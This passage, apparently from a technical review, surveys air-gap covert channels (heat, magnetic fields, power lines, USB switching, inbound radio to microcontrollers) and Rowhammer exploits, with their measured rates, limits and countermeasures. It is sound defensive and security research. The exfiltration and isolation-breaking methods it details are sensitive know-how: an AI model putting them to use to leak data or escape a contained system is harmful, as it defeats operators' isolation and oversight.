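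Removing the speakers still helps, mainly by shortening the range. The power supply can send 50 bits per second, compared with the 20 that Hanspach and Goetz achieved, but only within a metre and with many errors. At 6 metres it sends 5 bits per second, while their laptops still sent 20 at three times that distance. Fans can send data as far as 8 metres, but more than a hundred times more slowly than the laptops. A one-megabyte program takes 4.6 days to send at 20 bits per second, and a year and a half through a fan at 10 bits per minute. The channels without speakers are useful for stealing keys and passwords, but hardly for anything larger.

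The evidence is also stronger for speakers, because several independent teams have sent data with near-ultrasonic sound, while the fan, disk, power supply and screen results in the table all come from one laboratory at Ben-Gurion University.

### Noise, listeners and countermeasures

People can hear some of these channels. Fan tones lie between about 100 and 600 Hz, well within normal hearing, so the attacker might have to wait until the room is empty or use small changes that pass for ordinary fan noise. The disk signal was barely audible at a metre, but bursts of noise from other programs moving the disk's arm can interrupt a message.

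Server rooms are a harder setting than the offices and laboratories in these experiments, because they are full of loud fans and their machines often have no screens. The one server in POWER-SUPPLaY produced the weakest signal of the six machines that Guri compared, 10 to 20 dB above the noise at 20 centimetres, and he left it out of the data tests. A confined system in a data centre would probably do much worse than the table suggests, although none of the experiments measured this.

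Hanspach and Goetz tested a software filter that suppresses sound above 18 kHz, which allows the speakers to stay in place. It stopped all inaudible transmission in their set-up. The filter has to run where malware cannot bypass it, so they proposed putting it in a separate, trusted part of the operating system. Such filters weaken tones just above the cut-off least, so this one may not stop SmartAttack. A filter also has no effect on sound from fans, disks, power supplies or screens, because that sound does not pass through the audio system.

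The papers on those sources propose countermeasures but report almost no tests of them. DiskFiltration comes closest, reporting that the signal was still received with the disks' built-in noise reduction left at its default setting, which is usually on. Noise detectors raise false alarms, and masking noise loud enough to cover the audible range would disturb the staff. Wang and colleagues consider soundproofing expensive and masking impractical.

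Keeping microphones out of the room would block every channel in the table, and some secure sites already ban phones and other recording devices near sensitive computers. The ban also has to cover watches and, because of MOSQUITO, any less trusted computer with a loudspeaker.

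## Heat, magnetic fields and power-line signals from processor load

A computer has to draw current even when a microphone ban blocks sound and copper shielding blocks radio. When a program alternates between heavy work and idling, the processor's heat and the magnetic field around its supply wires rise and fall with the load. So does the current that the power supply draws through the mains cable.

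Researchers at Ben-Gurion University built separate covert channels using heat, magnetic fields and power-line signals from processor load. The channels' speeds range from a few bits an hour to a thousand bits a second.

### Heat between two desktop computers

Security rules often require an employee to use one computer for an isolated network and another for the internet, and both are usually at the same desk. BitWhisper, by Guri, uses heat to send data between two such computers that are already infected. The sender runs its processor at full load, and its fans blow out warm air, some of which heats the computer next to it. The receiver detects the change with the temperature sensors that desktops use to prevent overheating.

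The reading from the sensor inside the receiving computer's processor jumps whenever that computer does work of its own. A sensor elsewhere on the main circuit board suits the receiving program better because it follows the temperature of the surrounding air more closely. Its reading stayed at 32 °C during half an hour of writing, web browsing and video, so somebody can use the receiving computer normally while a message arrives. The sending computer works best when nobody else is using it, for example at night.

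Full load raised the sending computer's processor temperature by about 20 °C almost at once, but readings from other sensors on its circuit board took half an hour to rise by 10 °C. With the two computer cases side by side, the receiving computer registered a rise of 1 °C after 3 minutes and 4 °C after 26 minutes. Each centimetre of separation delayed the first 1 °C rise by about 0.35 minutes, so it took roughly 10 minutes at 20 cm. At 30 to 35 cm, the receiver registered a rise of at most 1 °C, the smallest change its sensors could detect, and beyond 40 cm it detected nothing.

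The computers then have to cool down before a new rise in temperature can be detected. Inside the sender's case, the temperature took 1 to 3 minutes to fall by one degree. In a test with one computer on top of the other, the receiver took 8 to 10 minutes to cool by the first degree.

Guri gives BitWhisper's rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour. At 8 bits per hour, each bit takes 7.5 minutes, which fits the measured heating and cooling times. If a substantial temperature change takes 3 minutes, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a maximum of about 10 bits per hour at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Better coding could therefore raise the rate somewhat, but a heat channel would still be slow.

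At the highest rate, 8 bits per hour, a 128-bit encryption key takes 16 hours to send, an eight-character password (64 bits) takes 8 hours, and a 4,096-bit key takes about three weeks. At the lowest rate, the 128-bit key takes more than five days. These times exclude the preamble and any error correction.

The position of the computers matters as much as the distance. When they stood back to back, the receiver took almost 10 minutes to warm by one degree and did not warm by a second in 40 minutes of heating. When the back of the sender faced the side of the receiver from 6 cm away, the first degree took less than 2 minutes. Two computers on a table in the middle of a room needed about 25 minutes, because the warm air escaped instead of collecting against a wall or under a desk. A remote attacker cannot choose the arrangement and usually does not know it, but the infected computers can search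 for each other by sending bursts of heat, which Guri calls thermal pings.

BitWhisper's main advantage is that it works in both directions with ordinary desktop parts and no speaker, microphone or radio. The two computers take turns sending and receiving. In one demonstration, a computer sent its neighbour a command to aim and fire a toy rocket launcher plugged into a USB port. Short commands like this can be useful even at a rate far too slow for sending documents. When the sending program ran in a virtual machine, the receiver warmed by 3 °C instead of 4 °C, and the delay was about the same.

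HotSpot, a later system that Guri lists in his 2024 overview, uses a smartphone instead of another computer to measure the heat.

### Magnetic fields and the Faraday cage

A Faraday cage is a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. A changing field drives currents in the metal, and those currents produce a field of their own that largely cancels the original on the far side. The faster the field changes, the stronger this effect. Engineers estimate how far a field penetrates into a metal with the skin depth, the thickness over which its strength falls to about 37%:

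δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency of the field and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly it responds to magnetism. For copper, the skin depth is less than a hundredth of a millimetre at 100 MHz, in the FM radio band, but about 9 millimetres at 50 Hz. A thin copper sheet therefore blocks radio waves but lets through much of a slowly changing magnetic field. The formula is only a rough guide for a real cage, because the cage's size and shape also matter.

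In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) calculated how much closed metal cubes with walls 0.5 to 3 millimetres thick would weaken a magnetic field. Below 50 Hz, the reduction was at most 5 dB, which leaves more than half of the field's strength. Similarly, a compass works inside a Faraday cage because the Earth's field is almost constant.

Low-frequency magnetic fields are hard to receive from far away, however, because their strength falls with the cube of the distance. The field is 125 times weaker at 1 metre than at 20 centimetres, so an attacker would have to hide a receiver near the target. ODINI's receiver was a commercial magnetic sensor that takes up to 154 readings a second. The sending program switched the processor between busy and idle at frequencies below 50 Hz and encoded data with on-off keying.

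ODINI's maximum speed of 40 bits per second and maximum range of 1 to 1.5 metres come from different tests, though people sometimes combine them because the paper lists them next to each other. On the three machines in the error tests, 40 bits per second worked without errors only when the sensor was within about 5 cm. At 20 cm, 20% to 30% of the bits were wrong at that rate, although data sent at 10 bits per second still arrived intact. At 1 metre the only usable rate was 1 bit per second, with no errors from a server, 10% from a desktop and 20% from a mini PC.

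The server reportedly sent a 21-bit sequence without errors over 1.5 metres at 5 bits per second, which does not fit the other results. The same server had a 20% error rate at 1.2 metres, even at a fifth of that speed. One short message is too little evidence to establish the longer range.

The direct evidence about the cage is also limited. With a desktop inside a Faraday cage and the sensor a metre away, the team detected a steady 4.7 Hz signal at about three times the power of the noise (4.8 dB). This confirms that the field escapes the cage, but detecting a steady tone is easier than decoding a message.

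ODINI's rates are well below the channel's theoretical capacity, which Guri and colleagues used the Shannon–Hartley formula to estimate at 30 to 300 bits per second for desktops and servers, depending on distance. A better sensor and better coding would probably raise them. The signal also survived conditions that weaken some of the radio channels. It was as strong from a virtual machine as from the host computer, and at 20 cm its signal-to-noise ratio fell only from 36 dB on an idle machine to 32 dB during a backup.

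Blocking the magnetic field requires different materials from those in an ordinary Faraday cage. Mu-metal, an alloy with very high magnetic permeability, shields better than copper, but rooms lined with several layers of it are expensive and weigh several tonnes. A site could also mask the signal with a magnetic field generator, which can produce a field hundreds of times stronger than the processor's. Because the processor's field fades quickly with distance, keeping sensors a few metres away looks like the cheapest defence.

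Almost all phones contain a magnetic sensor for their compass, so keeping every such sensor away means banning phones. *MAGNETO* (Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici, 2018) used a phone as the receiver. Phone systems do not treat the compass as a means of communication, so it stays on in airplane mode, and an app can read it with basic permissions. The channel also works when the phone is in a shielding case, but the phone must be taken out before it can pass the data on.

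This convenience comes with a much shorter range. MAGNETO carried 0.2 to 5 bits per second over distances up to about 12 centimetres. At 5 cm, the processor's activity raised the phone's reading from about 57.3 to 57.9 microteslas, a change of 1%. Most of the reading is probably the Earth's magnetic field, which has a similar strength. The phone would need to have the attacker's app on it already and be almost touching the computer.

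According to Guri and colleagues, Matyunin and others had already used a phone's compass in 2016 to receive data from a laptop through the magnetic field of its hard disk, at up to 2 bits per second over a few centimetres. Using the processor instead extends the method to computers without magnetic disks.

### The mains cable

A computer needs a mains cable even when it has no network cable, and the mains cable can carry a faster signal than a slow magnetic field can. A modern computer's power supply converts the mains voltage by switching current on and off rapidly. When a program makes the processor's demand for power rise and fall thousands of times a second, a weak signal with the same rhythm travels back along the cable. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) recovered data from this signal using a current sensor that clamps around a cable without cutting it. They connected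 the sensor to a laptop's audio input.

The researchers tested sensors at two points, on the cable that fed the computer and at the main electrical panel. At the panel, the computer's current is mixed with current for everything else on the same phase, which is one of the separate supply lines that carry the building's power. The laboratory had several desktop computers, network equipment, lights and a television.

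| Sender | Tapping point | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Computer's own cable | 1,000 | 0% |
| Server | Computer's own cable | 100 | 0% |
| Server | Computer's own cable | 333 | 4.8% |
| Server | Computer's own cable | 500 | 26% |
| Desktop | Main panel | 3 | 0% |
| Desktop | Main panel | 10 | 4.2% |

The hundredfold drop at the panel comes mainly from noise, because cables inside a building weaken these frequencies by only about 10 dB per kilometre. A signal at the panel is still useful to an attacker, since the panel may be outside the room that the defenders guard most closely. The panel tests sent 200 random bits three times at each rate. If all 600 bits arrive without an error, the true error rate could still be up to about 0.5%, but this is firmer evidence than several of the radio and sound experiments provide.

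The program used frequency-shift keying with two frequencies. Below 5 kHz, noise on the computer's own cable corrupted more than a quarter of the bits, and the equipment measured nothing above 24 kHz. This left a usable band 19 kHz wide. Most mains filters are designed for higher frequencies and do little to block the signal.

Guri and colleagues suggest that eight frequencies instead of two would raise the rate to 4,000 bits per second. Their own formulas do not support this figure. With M frequencies and a time T for each transmitted symbol, they give the bit rate R and the required bandwidth B as:

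R = log₂(M) / T

B ≈ (4M + 3) / T

With two frequencies and a symbol time of one millisecond, R is 1,000 bits per second and B is 11 kHz, which fits within the usable band. With eight frequencies and the same symbol time, R is 3,000 bits per second, but B is 35 kHz, nearly twice the usable band. Longer symbols would make the signal fit but reduce the rate to about 1,600 bits per second, a modest improvement on the demonstrated rate.

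Running in a virtual machine limits PowerHammer more than ODINI. The software that manages the virtual machine regularly interrupts the program, so it could only produce signals up to about 7 kHz. On the computer's own cable, that leaves 2 kHz of the usable band, enough for roughly 180 bits per second by the same formulas. At the panel, the quieter frequencies were above 15 kHz, which the program couldn't produce. Slow signals avoid this problem because a brief interruption hardly changes a temperature, or a magnetic field that varies a few times a second.

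Other work on the same computer also interferes with the signal. Writing, video and a backup reduced it from more than 20 milliamperes to between 10 and 15, and heavy calculations sharply increased the error rate. The server's signal was already weaker than the desktop's, by 15 dB above 12 kHz. A busy server would therefore be a poor sender, even though it draws a lot of power. These milliampere currents are far smaller than the load changes of whole data centres, which can be large enough to affect the grid.

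Other teams' work supports the general method. In 2017, Spolaor and colleagues made a phone send data to a charging station by varying its processor load. According to Choi and colleagues, Spolaor's team achieved 1.25 bits per second, and a later version called CovertPower reached 10. In these experiments, a power monitor in the charging station measured the phone's power consumption.

### Switching USB devices

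In SPECTER, Choi and colleagues reversed that direction and sent data from the computer to the phone. The program changes the power-management settings of a USB device, or tells the operating system to disable and re-enable it, without varying the processor's load. This requires administrator rights, which BitWhisper, ODINI and PowerHammer do not need.

The team describes the method as power control but did not establish that the USB port stops supplying power. Disabling a device in software may leave the voltage on the cable unchanged. They measured how the attached devices responded. On a Windows laptop, the mouse stopped and its light went out when the program disabled it. A webcam and a USB hub also worked as visible signals, at a quarter of the mouse's speed. A headset adapter kept playing sound, and a keyboard produced no reliable difference. On the Ubuntu desktop, none of the five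 devices worked as a visible signal.

An iPhone and a Samsung phone worked with both computers and were slightly faster with the laptop. The Samsung phone worked with the desktop only after its USB setting was changed from the default.

With the radio antenna on the mouse cable, the team looked at activity near 5 MHz. They report two examples, of 6 and 48 bits, in which the received data matched the transmitted data. They did not measure how reception changes with distance, and they give no error rates for any of the three reception methods. SPECTER shows that software can signal through devices people consider harmless, but it has been measured less thoroughly than PowerHammer. It also leaves records on the computer of the same device being repeatedly disabled and re-enabled, which is unusual. Choi and colleagues propose watching for such events but have not tested a detector.

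### What it costs to cross a barrier

The table shows how long each channel needs for a 128-bit key, without error correction.

| Channel | Receiver and position | Bits per second | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Neighbouring computer, within 40 cm | 0.0003–0.002 | 16 hours to 5 days |
| MAGNETO | Phone, within about 12 cm | 0.2–5 | 26 seconds to 11 minutes |
| ODINI | Magnetic sensor at 1 m | 1 | 2 minutes |
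| SPECTER | Phone on the charging cable | 0.2–0.25 | 9 to 11 minutes |
| PowerHammer | Current sensor at the main panel | 10 | 13 seconds |
| PowerHammer | Current sensor on the computer's cable | 1,000 | 0.13 seconds |

A magnetic field has to change slowly to pass through a Faraday cage, and a slowly changing signal has little bandwidth, which limits its data rate. ODINI uses at most 50 Hz, whereas BitJabber, the fastest radio channel from computer memory, spread its signal over about 25 MHz. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, BitJabber's bandwidth could carry 500,000 times as much data, but a Faraday cage would block it.

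Heat carries data slowly because air and metal take time to change temperature. BitWhisper has this limitation, but its receiver is a computer already on the desk, which can also send data back. PowerHammer is faster because a copper wire carries its signal across the air gap, but someone has to attach a sensor to that wire. Moving the sensor from the computer's power cable to the electrical panel, which is easier to reach, cuts the speed by 99%.

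These limits are often acceptable for small secrets. *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper about cryptocurrency wallets kept on isolated computers, estimates that leaking a private key takes seconds or minutes through the power line and minutes through a magnetic field. A 256-bit key would take 26 seconds at PowerHammer's panel rate and a little over 4 minutes at ODINI's rate for 1 metre, which agrees with those estimates.

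Transmitting a one-megabyte program would take 2.2 hours through the computer's own mains cable, 9 days through the electrical panel, 3 months through a magnetic field at 1 metre, and at least 114 years by heat.

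## Receiving radio on devices that have no radio

Most of the channels described so far only carry data out of a computer. A program that can only send cannot find out whether anyone received its message. It can repeat the message or add error-correcting bits, but it has to guess how much of this is needed to overcome the noise. It also cannot receive new instructions, so its author has to decide in advance what it should look for and do.

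A receiver that detects an error can request the message again only if the link works in both directions. In *MOSQUITO*, where two computers exchange ultrasound through their loudspeakers, each message has 32 bits of data and 8 check bits for detecting errors. Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *LaserShark*, argue that a real attack on an isolated system needs two-way communication so that the attacker can give the malware orders, update it and collect what it finds. They consider 200 bits per second enough for orders, a rate at which a 100-character command takes 4 seconds.

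Earlier inbound channels relied on existing sensors, such as the temperature sensors that make BitWhisper a two-way channel. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, showed that circuit boards with no radio can receive radio signals without such a sensor. Their devices were built around microcontrollers, small single-chip computers that run gadgets, appliances and industrial equipment.

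### How a circuit board picks up a signal

In an ordinary radio receiver, an antenna turns the radio wave into a small voltage and an amplifier strengthens it. A mixer then shifts the signal to a lower frequency, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into numbers that software can process. Of these parts, the microcontrollers had only the converter, which normally measures things like battery voltage.

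The copper tracks on the circuit board act as the antenna. Radio waves between 300 and 1,000 MHz have wavelengths of 1 metre to 30 centimetres, and a conductor picks up a wave fairly well when it is about a quarter of the wavelength. Tracks and cables several centimetres long can therefore collect some of the signal. Board tracks had already acted as an accidental antenna in Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's evolved radio, a circuit found by an automated search.

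The converter is usually far too slow to follow a voltage that swings hundreds of millions of times a second. If the electronics responded in strict proportion to the wave, the upward and downward swings would cancel out and the converter's average reading would not change. But the circuits at a chip's pins are slightly non-linear. The simplest model of such a response is:

y = a · x + b · x²

Here x is the voltage that the wave produces, y is the circuit's response, and a and b are constants. For a wave x = A · cos(2πft), with amplitude A and frequency f, the squared term equals b · A²/2 plus an oscillation at twice the original frequency. The oscillation averages out, leaving a steady voltage of b · A²/2 that is present only while the transmitter is on and that a slow converter can measure. The diode in a crystal radio detects signals in the same way.

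Staat and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio rises more than proportionally with the radio power reaching the board, which they attribute to non-linear effects. They did not fit a formula, but this finding agrees with the model, in which the steady voltage is proportional to the radio power and the signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows with the square of that power. Doubling the distance in open air leaves a quarter of the radio power and would leave a sixteenth of the signal-to-noise ratio.

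### Fourteen devices

Staat and colleagues tested two boards of their own design and 12 commercial devices: eight hardware wallets, three development boards and a hobby drone. Hardware wallets store cryptocurrency keys, and some are sold as air-gapped. The team placed a transmitter of about 20 watts a metre away and compared the converter's readings with the transmitter on and off.

All 14 devices responded to some frequencies between 300 and 1,000 MHz, but only five responded across the whole range. One wallet, the Ledger Flex, responded only between 500 and 600 MHz, and through two of the 44 internal connections its converter could read. The drone responded at every frequency from 200 to 1,000 MHz. At its best frequency, the signal was about 1.6 million times as strong as the noise (62 dB), compared with 13 times (11 dB) for the weakest wallet.

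On one development board, the team checked whether the board itself was receiving the signal. One connection stopped responding when they removed the USB cable, which had been acting as the antenna. Another worked equally well on battery power, and a third worked better. Turning the board made reception stronger or weaker but did not eliminate it.

The team also compared six copies of this board and found 55 combinations of connection and settings that worked on all six, although other connections worked on only some of them. An attacker could therefore buy and study a copy of the target and expect some of the findings to carry over.

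These tests used bare circuit boards. Preliminary results suggest that devices still receive signals inside their normal cases, but that some cases weaken the effect. The team also replaced the wallets' microcontrollers with identical blank chips to get around the software protections. The tests therefore show that the hardware can receive radio, but not that an attacker can get the necessary program onto a wallet.

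### Sending data to the board

The data tests used one development board and on-off keying at 1,000 bits per second, again with a 20-watt transmitter. At 3 metres, all of the roughly 12,000 bits arrived correctly. At 20 metres, 781 of 12,565 bits were wrong, an error rate of 6.2%.

Staat and colleagues tested reception at 20 metres and reception without line of sight separately, though their paper's comparison with earlier work lists the two side by side. The 20-metre test had a clear line of sight. In the test through a concrete wall, the board was 5 metres away. They report recovering the message through the wall but give no error rate.

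The researchers blame most of the errors on interference from the cable traffic that carried the board's readings to a computer for decoding. Malware in a real attack would decode the signal on the device, which would avoid this interference but has not been demonstrated. If the 6.2% of errors fell at random, the channel could carry at most about 670 bits per second after error correction. At that rate, a 100-character command would take just over a second and a one-megabyte program 3.3 hours.

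The paper's figure of 100,000 bits per second rests on much less evidence. The team sent alternating ones and zeros at that speed and could still see the pattern in the readings, although neighbouring bits had begun to blur together. They did not measure an error rate, so the figure indicates what the hardware might support with better decoding.

The board is a very poor receiver. At 20 metres, about 0.2 milliwatts of the transmitter's 20 watts reached it, while an ordinary Wi-Fi receiver can work with roughly a billionth of a milliwatt. An attacker who can get close needs only a small transmitter. A 50-milliwatt transmitter delivers the same power from 1 metre away, and the team confirmed that this works, with 7.9% of the bits wrong.

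Because the computer is a poor receiver, the attacker compensates with a stronger transmitter, whereas in the outbound channels they can use a better receiver to pick up the computer's weak signal. The main limits are how much equipment the attacker can bring near the target and whether anyone notices the transmission.

### Earlier ways in

Staat and colleagues compare their method with five earlier inbound channels.

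| Channel | Part that receives | Distance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.002 |
| Laser | Indicator light (LED) | 25 m | 18,200 |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | 8 m | 166 |
| Infrared light | Camera | 130 m | 100 |
| High-power radio | Temperature sensor | 20 m | 2.5 |
| Radio, Staat and colleagues | Circuit board | 20 m | 1,000 |

In their comparison, only the two radio channels work without line of sight. Some of the other entries look different in the original papers.

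The laser channel is the fastest. An LED turns current into light, but it also produces a small current when light of a suitable colour hits it. If the LED connects directly to the processor, software can detect the resulting voltage. Kühnapfel and colleagues checked the specifications of 1,394 circuit boards that run Linux and found LEDs connected this way on nearly half.

They sent 1,000-byte packets over 30 metres without a bit error, slightly further than the table shows. However, the receiver in the long-distance tests was a Raspberry Pi connected to the kind of LEDs found in a desk telephone. In a test at 30 centimetres, two commercial routers were 5.5 times slower than the Raspberry Pi. The telephone's circuit also includes a capacitor, which stores charge and slows the signal. With one in the circuit, the rate dropped to 200 bits per second, but the range grew to 40 metres. The attacker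 also has to keep a powerful, potentially dangerous laser beam on a tiny light, and small vibrations of the building can move the beam off target.

In the infrared channel, an attacker outside flashes a lamp at a surveillance camera, using infrared light that the camera can detect but people cannot see. Malware on the isolated network reads the message from the camera's video. *aIR-Jumper* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2017) reports 15 bits per second with one LED and 120 with eight, using cameras that record 30 frames a second. The 130 metres in the table matches the distance that the paper's lamp can illuminate and is not a measured communication range. For the inbound range, the paper relies on other researchers' work on communication between LEDs and cameras.

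The table lists a microphone as the receiver for ultrasound, but *MOSQUITO* used loudspeakers or headphones as microphones. Its maximum range was 9 metres, where it reached only 10 bits per second according to Kühnapfel and colleagues. The method does not work with loudspeakers that have a built-in amplifier, as most computer loudspeakers now do.

Earlier work on radio used much stronger fields. Kasmi, Lopes Esteves and Valembois (2015), in *Air-gap Limitations and Bypass Techniques*, found that a radio field could falsely raise a computer's temperature reading. At 300 MHz, a field of 23 volts per metre raised the reading by 5 °C. At 33 volts per metre, the fans sped up and the network connection failed, and at 65 the computer restarted. A signal that is too strong can therefore crash the receiver or alert its users. Kasmi and colleagues expected a rate of 2.5 bits per second. According to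 Staat and colleagues, this channel needs 3,100 watts to cover 20 metres, about 155 times the power of their own transmitter.

The comparison is also incomplete. In *HVACKer* (2017), Mirsky, Guri and Elovici used heat from an air-conditioning system to send commands to infected computers. If the air conditioning is connected to the internet, the attacker can take it over remotely, so nobody has to bring a transmitter to the building. Kasmi and colleagues also mention aiming a laser at a document scanner, a method Adi Shamir presented in 2014.

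The laser is still faster and reaches further than the demonstrated radio link. The main advance in *Talking to the Airgap* is that the target needs no camera, loudspeaker or visible light, so removing them does not close the channel.

### What the attacker needs

All 14 devices used microcontrollers from the STM32 family. Staat and colleagues did not test servers, AI accelerators, laptops or phones. They think the method might extend to laptops and phones, but an operating system may not give programs detailed enough hardware readings. The same obstacle would apply to a program on a server, even if some component on the server's circuit board responded to radio.

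The program needs deeper control of the device than most outbound channels require, because it has to change how the chip's pins and converter work. A pin used for reception cannot do its normal job at the same time, so the device might visibly malfunction. Ordinary calculations did not disturb reception in initial tests.

The attacker also has to know the hardware well enough to choose a frequency it responds to. If the device is custom-built and they can't get a copy, they could try settings that work on similar devices and transmit over a wide range of frequencies. Unlike a normal radio, the board cannot tune in to one frequency and reject others, so a strong transmitter nearby could drown out the message.

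The team did not demonstrate a two-way link, although they see no physical obstacle to combining their receiver with a known method of sending radio from a circuit board. Until someone does so, the attacker cannot confirm by radio that a command arrived. A program also cannot start communication over this channel, because someone outside has to transmit.

### Shielding and board design

Staat and colleagues tested shielding as a countermeasure by putting a battery-powered development board in a plastic case, in the same case wrapped in aluminium foil, and in a dedicated shielding box. Enclosing the board in metal removed any visible response to the transmitter. They tested only one board, and they warn that shielding a real product is harder because it requires checking every possible reception path.

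Sites that already shield equipment against leaks get some protection, since the shielding also blocks incoming radio waves. But standard emission tests measure only what a device gives off, so a device could pass and still be sensitive to a strong signal from outside.

The other countermeasure was a ground plane, a continuous layer of copper that reduces the radio energy the tracks pick up. The team built two boards that were similar except that only one had a ground plane. All 87 connections to the converter responded to radio on the board without it, compared with 53 on the other board. On two representative connections, the ground plane lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 dB, to less than a hundredth of its value. Under the square-law model, however, an attacker could make up a loss of 20 dB by transmitting with ten times the power or moving to about a third of the distance.

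The paper also suggests monitoring the radio spectrum for unusual signals and jamming the area around an isolated device, but the team tested neither.

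## Rowhammer on processors

In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads its own part of main memory, which changes data elsewhere that the program has no permission to write. Unlike a covert channel, the attack needs no receiver, because the attacker only wants to change something inside the machine. The receiver was the hardest requirement to meet in most of the demonstrations so far.

### How reading one row changes another

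Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form a grid, and those in the same row share a control wire. When the processor requests data in a row, the chip raises the voltage on this wire, which opens the row. The capacitors release their charge into a set of amplifiers, which detect the values and write them back. The amplifiers hold the data until the chip closes the row, so further reads of the open row do not disturb the capacitors.

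The capacitors also leak charge, so the chip has to refresh every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. It does this by opening the row, which makes the amplifiers restore the full charge. If a capacitor loses too much charge before its next refresh, the amplifiers read the wrong value and write it back.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes nearby rows leak charge faster, but they did not establish exactly how. One possibility is that each voltage change on the row's control wire briefly induces a small voltage on the next wire, which partly opens that row and lets charge escape. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can interfere with each other, but the problem had grown as cells became smaller, held less charge and sat closer together.

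A single opening has almost no effect. To flip a bit, a program has to open a row many times before the next refresh restores its neighbours. The number of openings that fit into one refresh interval is:

N = T / t

Here T is the refresh interval and t is the shortest practical time between two openings of the same row. With T at 64 milliseconds and t at 55 nanoseconds, N is about 1.16 million. Kim and colleagues measured the minimum number of openings needed to flip a bit on three highly vulnerable memory modules (the small boards of chips that plug into a computer). The weakest module needed 139,000, which take less than 8 milliseconds.

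The researchers tested 129 modules of DDR3, the standard memory of the time, from three manufacturers. Bits flipped in 110 of them, or 85%. Most of the 19 modules without errors were among the oldest, and every module made in 2012 or 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 could flip. Reading repeatedly from a row that stayed open caused no errors, which confirmed that opening and closing a row causes them.

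These tests used purpose-built equipment that controlled the memory directly. Kim and colleagues also ran a short program on four ordinary processors, but under a memory-testing tool instead of a normal operating system. On one Intel processor, it flipped 22,871 bits in a two-gigabyte module. On an AMD processor, which accessed memory about half as fast, it flipped 59. The program only read data and used no privileged instructions. Kim and colleagues expected somebody could turn this into an attack that took control of a computer, but left that to others.

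The flips mostly recur in the same places, although they look random at first. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, describe the locations as consistently predictable. Goswami, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *HammerSim*, repeated the same test 1,000 times on newer memory and found that the number of different bits that flipped levelled off. Small manufacturing variations make some cells weaker than others, and there are only so many weak cells. An attacker can therefore look for a weak cell first and then decide how to use it.

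### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built the first two Rowhammer exploits and described them on Google's Project Zero security blog. They tested 29 laptops with DDR3 memory and saw bit flips on 15. They warned that the sample was too small to be representative and that finding no flips did not prove a laptop safe.

Their first exploit escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that let web applications run machine code in Google's Chrome browser. Before running a program, Native Client checked that it contained only safe instructions. One of the permitted instruction sequences limited where the program could jump. Flipping a single bit in that sequence after the check could make the jump use a different, unrestricted destination, which let the program reach instructions hidden inside harmless-looking ones without being detected.

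The program could read its own code, so it could check whether each flip was useful. Seaborn and Dullien knew how to exploit 13% of the possible flips. If all possible flips were equally likely, a program would need about eight on average to get one it could exploit. Google blocked this exploit by forbidding an instruction it used to make each read reach the memory chips. Operating systems could not forbid the instruction for ordinary programs.

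The second exploit gave an ordinary Linux program control of all the machine's memory. It attacked the page table, the record of which physical memory each program may read and write. Memory is divided into blocks called pages, and each table entry holds the number of the physical page that the program reaches at a given address. Only the operating system may edit these entries.

Suppose a toy computer has 16 physical pages, numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary. A program has three pages of its own, called A, B and C, and its page table is in physical page 1101.

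| Program's page | Physical page before the flip | Physical page after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 | 0110 |
| B | 1001 | 1101 |
| C | 0011 | 0011 |

One bit in the entry for B has changed from 0 to 1, so page B now leads to physical page 1101, which holds the page table. By writing to page B, the program can now change which physical pages it has access to. For example, it can change the entry for C to 0000 and then read or overwrite whatever physical page 0000 contains, even if that is part of the operating system. By repeating this with other numbers, it can reach every physical page in the machine.

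Only one of the four possible one-bit changes to the entry for B, from 1001 to 1101, would have led to the page table. Seaborn and Dullien improved the odds by making the operating system fill most of the memory with page tables for their program. If 12 of the 16 pages in the toy computer held the program's page tables, a changed entry would lead to one of them about three times in four. On their test machine, filling three gigabytes this way took about three seconds.

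The attack also relied on bit flips recurring in the same cells. Flipping some bits in a page-table entry is useless to an attacker, for example when the resulting page number would exceed the machine's memory. The program therefore tested weak cells on its own data first and skipped any in an unhelpful position. It then released the page containing a suitable cell, which the operating system was likely to reuse for a page table. If the flip did not produce the right result, the program could try again.

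Seaborn and Dullien tested this on a machine with plenty of free memory. They expected it to take more work on a heavily loaded computer or from inside a Linux sandbox.

### Refreshing more often

The simplest defence is to refresh memory before an attacker can open a row often enough to flip bits. For the most vulnerable modules, Kim and colleagues found that the refresh interval had to fall from 64 to 8.2 milliseconds. Refreshing 7.8 times as often would increase the share of the memory's time it takes up from about 2% to about 16% on their equipment.

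A smaller increase in the refresh rate only slows the attack down. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit on one laptop in less than 5 minutes. After a firmware update that they believed had increased the refresh rate, it took almost 40 minutes.

Kim and colleagues proposed something cheaper, called PARA. Each time a row opens, the memory refreshes its neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that *N* openings pass without such a refresh is:

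(1 − p)^N

If *p* is one in a thousand and a flip needs 139,000 openings, this chance is less than one in 10^60. The defence keeps no record of past activity that an attacker could manipulate. But Goswami and colleagues note that the number of openings needed for a flip has fallen as memory has become denser. If it fell to 10,000, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. At 55 nanoseconds per opening, a program would get an uninterrupted run that long roughly once a second, so *p* would have to be higher and the extra refreshes would add more overhead.

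### Target row refresh and its blind spots

Manufacturers built target row refresh, or TRR, into DDR4 memory. The chip tracks rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. The tracking circuits must be small, so they can follow only a few rows at a time. The details differ between manufacturers, who kept them secret.

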